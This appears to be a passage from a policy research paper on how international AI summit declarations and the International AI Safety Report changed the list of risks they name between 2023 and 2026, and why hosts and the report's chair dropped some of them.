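The Paris Statement uses the word "risk" once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". This brought back disinformation, which had been absent at Seoul. The statement does not mention misuse or loss of control. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in "progressing international cooperation on AI safety", but does not indicate what that cooperation was meant to prevent. It also omits privacy, which all the earlier texts had mentioned. That is surprising in a statement with so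 many European signatories, though its references to human rights law and consumer protection may have seemed sufficient.

Leaders did not change the list of risks in the Paris Statement when they met. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a draft dated three days before the summit opened, which names the same risks in the same words. The clearest change after that draft was to replace a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" with one taking note of discussions in other forums. The drafters also added two footnotes. The host and the negotiators therefore wrote the list in the weeks before the summit.

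### New Delhi: energy and resources, but no misuse or loss of control

The New Delhi Declaration follows the seven "chakras", or pillars, of the Indian programme: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth with social good. Most of it is about spreading the benefits of AI. It names only three of the twelve risks, the same three that the Paris signatories had tied to an action.

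AI's environmental impact is the most clearly named risk. The signatories recognise "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", the only passage in which they plainly describe AI itself as causing a problem. They respond with a set of guiding principles and a playbook (a practical guide) on AI infrastructure. The mention of natural resources is a small addition to the Paris text, which dealt mostly with energy.

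The declaration gives more space to unequal access. The signatories want AI resources to be affordable for all countries, speak of removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure, and take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration covers labour through principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development, which would help countries prepare for "a future AI driven economy". It doesn't address what happens to people whom that economy doesn't need.

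"Action" means less in this column of the table than in the others. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note of" the documents in question, which means they acknowledge them without promising to use them. The Seoul ministers' plan to work on thresholds was also non-binding, but it had a deadline.

The declaration doesn't mention misuse or loss of control. It also omits disinformation, bias and the concentration of power, all of which appeared in the Paris declaration. The nearest thing to a safety measure is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. Someone could use it to test models for dangerous capabilities, but the signatories don't say which dangers they have in mind.

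As in Paris, officials had finished the wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft from 10 February. The final text, dated nine days later, differs only in small corrections. The draft already contains the phrase about "potential security aspects". The Council's cover note describes the draft as "revised", so governments may have bargained over that phrase earlier, but the paper does not show what it replaced or who asked for it.

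### Why counting words can mislead

Bologa argues that governments at New Delhi treated AI more as an economic asset than as a hazard. As evidence, she correctly notes that the New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". "Risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, counting phrases such as "risk-based", and once in the Paris declaration.

The Paris signatories were worried about energy and jobs but didn't call them risks, so these counts make it look as if interest in AI's harms had almost vanished by then. Counting words can also overstate concern. The Paris Statement uses "safety" four times, twice in references to the earlier summits and their work, and never next to a description of something dangerous. Length affects the counts too, since the Seoul Ministerial Statement is about twice as long as the New Delhi Declaration and has more room for specific harms.

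Coding the texts by risk avoids some of these problems, but it can't show what the negotiators intended. Diplomats sometimes choose a vague phrase so that governments that disagree can all sign it, and "potential security aspects" may be one such phrase.

A declaration is also only one product of a summit. In New Delhi, Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report and several civil society groups discussed how to test advanced models, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Its contributors, who took part in the summit, conclude that safety was no longer the organising idea there but was still treated as a practical problem of testing and standards.

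One declaration is also poor evidence of what a host country cares about. In July 2024, ministers from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence met in New Delhi and adopted another declaration named after the city. In it, they acknowledged risks "related to safety and security and potential malicious uses" (GPAI, 2024). The declaration from the summit held there 19 months later did not include misuse.

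### Who signed

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on the fuller list of countries |
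| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations by 21 February, 91 by 24 February, 92 on a later list |

Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand signed at Seoul, though they had not been at Bletchley. China did send representatives to Seoul, and Ritchie and colleagues note that it signed again in Paris.

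Counts of the Paris declaration's signatories vary because people counted different things. The French presidency's release of 11 February numbers 73 signatories but lists Estonia twice, which leaves 57 countries and 15 organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries, adding Cambodia and keeping only two of the organisations. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its figure to the French presidency, but neither list contains 61 countries. Late signatures may explain part of the difference, since Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the presidency said more countries could sign in the hours after the event. Britain and the United States refused to sign, as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* records.

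More countries joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit ended. On 21 February, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala.

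The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) still gave the figure as 91 in the second half of March. The foreign ministry's list has 92 entries, and the extra one appears to be Colombia. Two of the 92 are organisations (the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development), so 90 countries have endorsed the declaration, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States.

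The New Delhi text has the most signatories and the leaders' Declaration at Seoul has the fewest, yet both name only three of the twelve risks. Naming fewer risks therefore does not always go with more signatures.

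## Why did the summits in Paris and New Delhi move away from safety risks?

France had renamed its summit by May 2024, nine months before the meeting. Ministers at Seoul that month set a deadline for their work on risk thresholds "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France", according to a passage quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*. Donald Trump did not win the American presidency until that November, so his victory can't have prompted the new name.

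Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations and explained the new name in July 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the word "safety" tends to focus people on risks and keeps them from being "on the front foot". She also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". France would take stock of the voluntary commitments from the first two summits but would not seek new ones. She doubted that talk of frontier models or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) meant much to citizens around the world, and she preferred to discuss what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

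### Where safety went in Paris

The French organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 people joined the tracks' working groups, which met regularly from the summer of 2024. A steering committee with representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions gave the groups general guidance.

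Safety belonged to the trust track. The organisers promised it would cover AI's effects on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, and discrimination, but their description doesn't mention loss of control. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists "safe and reliable AI" for a wide range of users among the summit's objectives, which makes safety more a quality of the product than a subject in its own right.

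A month before the summit, this arrangement still looked fairly reassuring to people who cared about severe risks. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, writing for GovAI, which studies how to govern advanced AI, described the safety work begun at Bletchley as a core component of the trust track, but warned that a broader agenda might dilute it.

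Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote RUSI's commentary on the Paris summit, found that the organisers had cut safety from the agenda rather than just moved it down. Participants presented new security threats and company safety frameworks at hurriedly arranged events in hotels around the city, and discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a safety researcher and was plainly disappointed, but Laura Caroli, who followed the summit for CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives a similar account in *France's AI Action Summit*. She reports that many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul had written them, but used the main stage to show off new products.

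### How the French statement took shape

European governments saw the Paris Statement several times before the summit. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. The Commission revised the text in response and submitted a final version on 4 February.

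Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published a leaked draft dated 30 January. It already lists the same risks as the signed text and omits misuse and loss of control. It doesn't include the sentence about a mapping of AI governance, so the drafters must have added that in the week before the AI Action Summit draft of 7 February and later removed it.

A group co-chaired by France and India produced the mapping. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, explain that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months. The group compiled a review of existing initiatives but decided not to publish it, because its members couldn't verify what each organisation had reported about itself. That may be why the sentence disappeared. The recorded bargaining was over who governs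 AI, and nothing in these drafts indicates that any government tried to put loss of control back in.

A British government source told PYMNTS that Britain had concerns about particular language that it could not amend. Fifteen months earlier, British officials had written the first draft themselves.

### Two refusals and a speech

Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* adds that Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and that Downing Street denied following Washington. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse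 To Sign AI Declaration*, the prime minister's spokesperson was not aware of the American position.

The British explanation is accurate about the text, which does not mention national security. But governments often sign statements that leave out something they care about, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what Britain disagreed with. The Times, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, wrote that Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington. Britain could have had both motives.

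The American government gave no reasons, according to Law Gazette. The Times reports that the Americans had opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and pushed to remove such language. An earlier Times report, relayed by RUSI, says they had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He was there to talk about opportunity, and he made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and the administration would pursue growth that was good for workers. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection at some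 length. He also said, in the line that people remember, that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance's speech came too late to affect the statement. Although he attacked regulation and Macron defended it, CSIS points out that Vance clearly agreed with Macron's move away from risks and towards investment and opportunity.

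### India's programme and its finished text

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, in New Delhi. It organised its programme around three "sutras", or guiding principles. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists these as people, planet and progress. The seven chakras under these sutras supplied the headings of the New Delhi Declaration. Only one chakra, on trustworthy AI, had much to do with safety.

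India argued that most of the world's people had more to fear from missing out on AI than from AI itself. DW reports that speakers at session after session said a country shows leadership through the practical difference its models make, not through their power. They talked about affordable tools, Indian language models, health care and schools. The Indian government opened the summit to the public, and about 300,000 people came. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the technology ministry, told Brookings' contributors that this was a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

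India's national interests were also part of this case. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, describe India's approach as culturally grounded and focused on inclusion, and recommend outcomes "aligned with India's strategic interests". They write for an Indian defence think tank, so this is advice to the government, not its stated policy.

By the time leaders met on 19 February, the declaration's text was settled except for the list of signatories. The Council of the EU had circulated the revised draft of 10 February and, three days later, sent member states the same text as the declaration that the Commission would endorse on the Union's behalf. The text had a blank for the number of countries and "A", "B" and "C" in place of the signatories' names.

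India spent the last days of the summit seeking more signatories for the declaration, which came out a day late. On 20 February, technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

### The hosts' interests

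One explanation for the move away from safety is that France and India each used its summit to promote its own economy and standing. If so, the programme should have changed when the host changed, at steps the host controlled, and in ways that helped the host.

In Paris, the French government chose the summit's name and tracks, and Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Parts of the press kit read like a brochure for investors, advertising abundant low-carbon electricity, mainly from nuclear power, and faster permits for data centres. "Here we just 'plug baby, plug!'" Macron said in his speech, mocking Trump's slogan about drilling for oil. The environmental risk that France emphasised also suited a country with clean electricity to sell.

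New Delhi was similar. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, judges that the summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports a $200 billion boost for India. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) describes a showcase for American companies, including OpenAI, which announced a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Tata.

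Seoul is the best available comparison, because Britain was still co-host there. The agenda broadened to innovation and inclusivity, as one would expect with a new partner, but safety stayed on it. In their statement, the ministers described loss of control more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. France and India both signed that statement as guests, but left loss of control out of the statements they drafted as hosts, France nine months later and India a year after that. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of host mattered.

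This is still only one comparison, and the Seoul summit differed from Paris in other ways. It was a one-day event with about 30 governments, while more than 100 countries were represented in Paris. The leaders' Declaration at Seoul also named no severe risk, so the summits may have begun to move away from safety risks while Britain was still co-chair.

Economic interest alone also does not fully explain the shift. Britain wanted AI investment as much as France did, but Sunak chose to focus on misuse and loss of control. A government can promote itself by leading on safety, at least if no other government has already taken that role. Britain had taken it by 2024, which perhaps made opportunity and access more attractive themes for later hosts.

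### A new government in Washington

If Trump's election caused the shift, the programme should have changed after November 2024 and in the direction his administration wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary somewhat supports this explanation, since he thought the Paris summit was partly about adapting to political realities after the election.

The dates don't fit the explanation that American pressure moved the Paris summit away from safety risks. France had chosen the summit's name by May 2024, and people were working on its five tracks from that summer. In her July interview, Bouverot said that nobody knew how the American election would turn out. The content of the Paris Statement doesn't fit well either. The Americans reportedly wanted three subjects removed, but the French kept two of them, the environment and the United Nations, and accepted that the United States would not sign.

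Existential risk was the only missing subject that the Americans wanted left out. The leaked draft without it dates from ten days after Trump's inauguration, so American officials had some time to object. The draft that the Commission showed to European governments on 14 January would be better evidence, because Joe Biden was still president. If that draft included loss of control and it had been removed by the end of the month, the case for American influence would be much stronger. The Council's note doesn't describe the draft's contents, but given Bouverot's views, it would be surprising if loss of control had been included.

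American influence is easier to see in New Delhi. The body of the declaration, as reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not use the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "environment" or mention the United Nations. These omissions nearly match what the United States had objected to a year earlier. The absence of "inclusive" is especially odd because government posters across Delhi declared that "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE". Energy use is still in the text, but under the heading of efficiency. Disinformation, which Vance had attacked as a pretext for censorship, no longer appears.

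The signatories also promised to respect "national sovereignty" and described most of the summit's products as voluntary, so the United States could sign without giving anything up. On the Friday of the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government "totally" rejected the global governance of AI. The same day, the United States and India issued a separate declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

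This looks like Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, with a host trimming its draft to suit a powerful guest. It could also be the result of open bargaining or of Indian officials' own preferences. But even if the Americans got all the wording they wanted, that would explain only how the New Delhi text differs from the Paris one. Misuse and loss of control were already missing from the Paris statement, which the Americans refused to sign. It is also unclear whether the Trump administration would have objected to a sentence about biological weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the administration would accept a narrow focus on the security risks of the most advanced models more readily than broad rules for the whole economy.

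### Countries left out of the first summits

Twenty-eight governments attended the Bletchley summit. If the governments that joined later caused the shift away from safety risks, access and training should have become more prominent as more countries joined, and the new countries should have been the ones asking for them.

Bouverot said that wherever she went, she heard a "very loud and clear message" that countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia wanted computing power, data and practical training. The French organisers counted 119 countries that took part in none of the major international AI initiatives, and only seven that took part in all of them. They also found in their consultations that people did not want to be passive consumers of AI services.

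Much of this evidence comes from the hosts, who had their own reasons to hear that message. It is still believable, because the signatories of both later declarations gave a lot of space to access, and Brookings' contributors, who are not Indian officials, also thought a widespread fear of exclusion was behind the shift in focus from safety to the spread of AI.

The demand for access can't explain why the other risks were dropped, since a declaration can discuss both loss of control and computing power. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Seoul ministers covered weapons, loss of control and unequal access in one document. Agreement is harder with more governments, as CSIS observes of Paris, so a host who wants many signatures has a motive to drop contested passages. That doesn't show that the newcomers objected to those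 passages. In Paris, China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries on AI security.

### Doubts about the evidence

The organisers may have thought the severe risks were not real enough to discuss. In that case, they should have said so, kept the dangers with better evidence, and dropped the speculative ones.

Transformer reports that shortly before the summit Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. In her introduction to the press kit, she promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". The trust track fit this view, since it covered cyberattacks and malicious use but left out loss of control. The British government's paper for Bletchley had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed, so her doubts were not unusual, though "no evidence" was too strong.

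Doubts about the evidence do not easily explain what the French statement left out. The organisers had described cyberattack and malicious use as serious enough for the trust track, yet neither is in the statement. Anyone removing only the risks with weak evidence would have kept both. The doubts also came up rather late. When Bouverot explained the change of name in July 2024, she talked about people's mood and the need for results, and did not claim that the risks were unproven.

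Yoshua Bengio, the scientist in charge of assessing the evidence, also disagreed with her. He had published the first full International AI Safety Report shortly before the summit. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he said that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously. The hosts may well have been sincere in their doubts, but governments had commissioned the report to settle such questions, and the French organisers chose their tracks months before it was finished.

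The hosts' own priorities best explain the Paris agenda. The agenda changed after the host did, France controlled the steps at which it changed, and the American election came too late to have caused the change. Doubts about the evidence probably made it easier to drop loss of control from the agenda, and the demand for access explains much of what the hosts put in its place. India's part is less certain, because it inherited an agenda that no longer included severe risks and because the wording of its declaration suits the United States so well.

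### Displacement or a wider membership?

Many people who worked on severe risks thought the summits had lost their purpose. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the leaked Paris draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, urged countries not to sign the final version, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports a broader criticism of the New Delhi summit, that its declaration was too generic to protect the public.

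The move away from severe risks did not bring more concern for present harms. British critics in 2023 had wanted more attention to workers, but the Indian summit gave workers little. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". India's huge technology workforce may be unusually exposed to AI that writes code, but delegates heard little about that. The companies' voluntary commitments there were to share data on how people use AI and to improve it in neglected languages.

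Other observers welcomed the change. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three Oxford academics who work on the ethics and regulation of AI, were glad that the Paris signatories left behind a rhetoric of safety that focused on existential threats. An article on eTrade for all judged Paris a success because it rebalanced the discussion of risk towards inclusion and the public good. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, in Tech Policy Press, argues more narrowly that the label "safety" had misled people into thinking that government testers worried mainly about existential risk, when they were testing whether AI could help with weapons and cyberattacks. It adds that this work could continue under another name. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that audits AI, liked India's slogan of welfare and happiness for all, and told Perrigo that no credible summit in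 the West would have used it.

The series grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to about 90 for the New Delhi text. This growth was not guaranteed, since some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were thinking of asking for the summits to end. The series is also hard to replace. Dennis and colleagues point out that it is the only AI forum outside the United Nations where China regards itself as a founding member.

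The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but only the United States signed at Seoul and only China signed in Paris. When both endorsed the New Delhi text, the summits regained the joint support they had first received for a declaration that named misuse and loss of control. China's support in New Delhi was also rather limited, since its delegation was almost entirely absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

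Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the other signatures matter much, because hardly any country besides the United States and China builds frontier systems. This is a fair point about influence over those systems, but it is less relevant to the spread of AI, where many of the newcomers' decisions about schools, hospitals and electricity will matter a lot.

The larger membership does not show that the severe risks had to be left out. The Trump administration might have refused to sign a text that named them, and India would then have had to choose between naming the risks and getting the American signature. But the drafts of 10 and 13 February contain no passage naming these risks for the Americans to reject.

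## How much does the chair of the International AI Safety Report decide?

No government has to approve the International AI Safety Report, whereas a summit host has to find a text that other governments will sign. On paper, this gives Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired the report from the start, more control over its list of risks than any host has had over a declaration.

### The rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, gives the chair the final decision on the International AI Safety Report's scope, authorship and content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers who guide the writers.

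Governments have a weaker role and can't veto any of the text. Each government invited to Bletchley nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with the chair presiding, and its members comment on drafts. If they disagree, the chair seeks a consensus, and if that fails he decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

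The rules also put some limits on the chair. Reports should make no policy recommendations, cite only high-quality sources, and explain where experts disagree and why. They should also "aim to be comprehensive" about the capabilities and risks of whichever AI systems are in scope. So the chair can leave out whole kinds of AI, but he should try to cover all the risks of the kinds he includes.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report, describes a more collective process, in which the experts "collectively had full discretion over its content". Both later editions have a similar sentence. This is compatible with the rules if Bengio seldom overrules anyone, but outsiders can't tell how often he does.

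### Who appointed the chair

The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report, according to its web page on the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). He had already advised the Frontier AI Taskforce and reviewed the government's discussion paper for Bletchley. He wrote in the interim report that the government's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" had been important to him. The rules don't cover how to choose a successor or how long a chair should serve.

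Britain also staffs most of the report's secretariat, which is split between the British AI institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. For the 2026 edition, nine members were at the British institute and five at Mila. Under the rules, the secretariat advises the chair on which writers to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. That is a little more than "operational support", which is how the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the British contribution. An official in the secretariat could influence which comments get attention, though there is no sign that anyone has misused the position.

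It is unclear whether the same rules still apply. The original rules covered only the interim report and the first full report, and called for a review before any further reports. The only change logged on the government's web page since February 2024 is a July 2025 update to the list of panel members. The 2026 edition still gives the chair "ultimate responsibility", so his position probably hasn't changed much. But it describes the panel's role more restrictively than the old rules did, stating that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

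### From thirteen risks to eight

All three main editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" here means harm from the wide adoption of AI across society, which differs from its meaning in EU law. The table shows which risks have their own section. A risk marked "no" may still be mentioned elsewhere.

| Category | Risk | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
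|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes, widened to other crime |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use | Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, as "dual use science" | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
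| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic | Labour market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic | Global AI divide | Yes | Yes, for research and development | No |
| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic | Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic | Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic | Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic | Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

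The first list had many more risks than the two that British officials had originally picked for Bletchley. The government's own discussion paper had covered several of the others, so Bengio wasn't defying it by including them.

At first, the list seemed likely to stay broad. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio said he wanted the next edition to discuss the global AI divide and the environment in more detail. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) did so. Its section on the environment grew from no more than two pages to about eleven, slightly longer than the section on loss of control. The edition published a year later had no separate section on either subject.

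Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote that the new edition is narrower than its predecessor, which "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote doesn't mention the other two dropped sections, on the AI divide and market concentration. The one new section, on human autonomy, covers people who lose the habit of thinking critically because they rely on AI, and users of AI companions who become lonelier.

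The summit declarations had moved the other way, from cyberattack, weapons and loss of control to energy use and unequal access, so the hosts' wishes can't explain how the report's list changed.

The hosts do get a foreword, and ministers from South Korea, France and India each contributed one to the edition published before their own summit. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, titled his "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" and listed the concentration of power among the subjects the report reviews, although the report has no section on it. If his government had wanted the section on the AI divide restored, its nominee would have had no power under the rules to insist on it.

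### The reasons for narrowing

The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They give three reasons for this focus.

The first is what they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful measure, and one that waits may act too late. They argue that a careful review of the science is most valuable where the least is known, because the dilemma is worst there.

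That aim is sensible, but it doesn't explain the final list. The 2025 edition named several harms that were "already well established", including scams, intimate images made without consent, unreliable answers, biased outputs and privacy violations. Under the evidence dilemma, all five should have been dropped, but the 2026 edition dropped only the last two. The frontier definition doesn't explain the list either, because loneliness among users of AI companions depends at least as much on how many people use these apps as on how advanced the models are. Somebody had to judge each case, and under the rules the chair makes the final decision.

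The second reason is the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out risks at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. The governments' mandate for the report was loose enough to justify either list.

The third reason, to complement the broader work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, is more convincing. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), had already proposed two separate tracks, with the UN leading the broader one. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has since taken on some of what the report dropped. Its first findings included the environment and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's work still overlaps with the report's, though, because the panel devoted its first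 thematic brief to loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

The narrowing also fits badly with the old principle that reports should aim to be comprehensive about the risks of the systems in scope, because the report still covers general-purpose AI but fewer of its risks. Bengio and colleagues seem to have noticed the problem, since they call general-purpose AI the report's "scope" and emerging risks its "focus". In his foreword, however, Bengio writes that "we have narrowed the scope".

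He adds that they did so "following extensive consultation", but doesn't say whom they consulted, what the alternatives were or whether anyone objected. The British government, by contrast, had published a summary of its consultation for Bletchley. The planning phase ran from February to July 2025, but the report's account of its process starts later, with the review of drafts. The panel may have helped set the scope. Bengio thanked its members in 2024 for "initially shaping the report's scope", and IISD, a think tank that follows international negotiations, lists shaping the scope among their tasks for the 2026 edition. But that is hard to reconcile with "technical feedback only".

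### Was it the chair's doing?

The test used for summit hosts, checking whether a list changed when the convenor changed, doesn't work here because Bengio chaired every edition. His well-known worries about loss of control can't explain the change by themselves, because he already had them in 2024, when he approved a list of thirteen risks and asked for more on the environment.

Among other changes between the last two editions, the British institute that houses most of the secretariat replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. A British preference for security would explain why the report dropped bias and copyright, but not why it kept its section on jobs or added one on human autonomy.

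A new American government had also taken office, and it disliked talk of AI's environmental impact. That section might have been removed to keep the United States involved. But in Paris the Americans had reportedly also objected to any mention of existential risk, and the report kept its section on loss of control.

The UN panel remains the most plausible outside cause, although the General Assembly established it only on 26 August 2025, after the planning phase had ended. The UN's plans were already known by then. In the version of their 2024 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Pouget and colleagues had described the UN's move towards a report of its own. The most likely explanation is that Bengio and his advisers expected a broader body and chose to specialise. The UN's plans gave them a reason to drop some risks, but they chose which ones to drop.

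### Reviewers, writers and a recorded dissent

The chair's formal power matters less if the people around him disagree and can make themselves heard. The senior advisers to both full editions include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such warnings. The 2025 edition reflects this range, reporting that some experts consider loss of control implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe.

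The chair can change the writers from one edition to the next, though. Of the 28 members of the writing group in 2025, 13 wrote for the 2026 edition. Emma Strubell, known for her work on the energy that language models consume, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms for harms such as bias, were among the 15 who did not. Their absence may follow from the new scope, since a report without a section on energy has less need of an expert on it. But it also leaves fewer people in the group who would argue for restoring the section.

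The number of outside reviewers has grown. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited evidence from them and from civil society. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, which had not reviewed the earlier one. About thirty civil society organisations also commented on the 2026 edition, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Neither edition lists a trade union among its reviewers, although the report has always had a section on jobs and the exclusion of unions was one of the main complaints about the Bletchley summit.

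The interim report's section on differing views includes only one panel member's dissent, that of Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and might suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on how AI affects education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

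He got part of what he wanted. One of the key findings in 2025 was "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future", followed by a warning against fatalism. But neither later edition has a section on human rights assessments or differing views. Panel members may have been satisfied, or they may have preferred to settle their objections in private. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no objection to dropping bias or the AI divide.

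### What critics said about the framing

Pouget and colleagues criticised the report in 2024 for its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. Later editions addressed the last two criticisms by adding reviewers and continuing the series. Bengio first broadened the scope, as the critics wanted, but later narrowed it.

Roel Dobbe makes a different criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He accepts much of what the January 2025 edition found, including that technical methods for reducing risk still have serious limitations and offer none of the guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. But he argues that this is unsurprising, because safety doesn't come from technical fixes alone. He draws on system safety, a tradition in which engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations. If a hospital's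 chatbot recommends a wrong dose, for instance, training the model better might help, but so might giving nurses the time and authority to check its answers.

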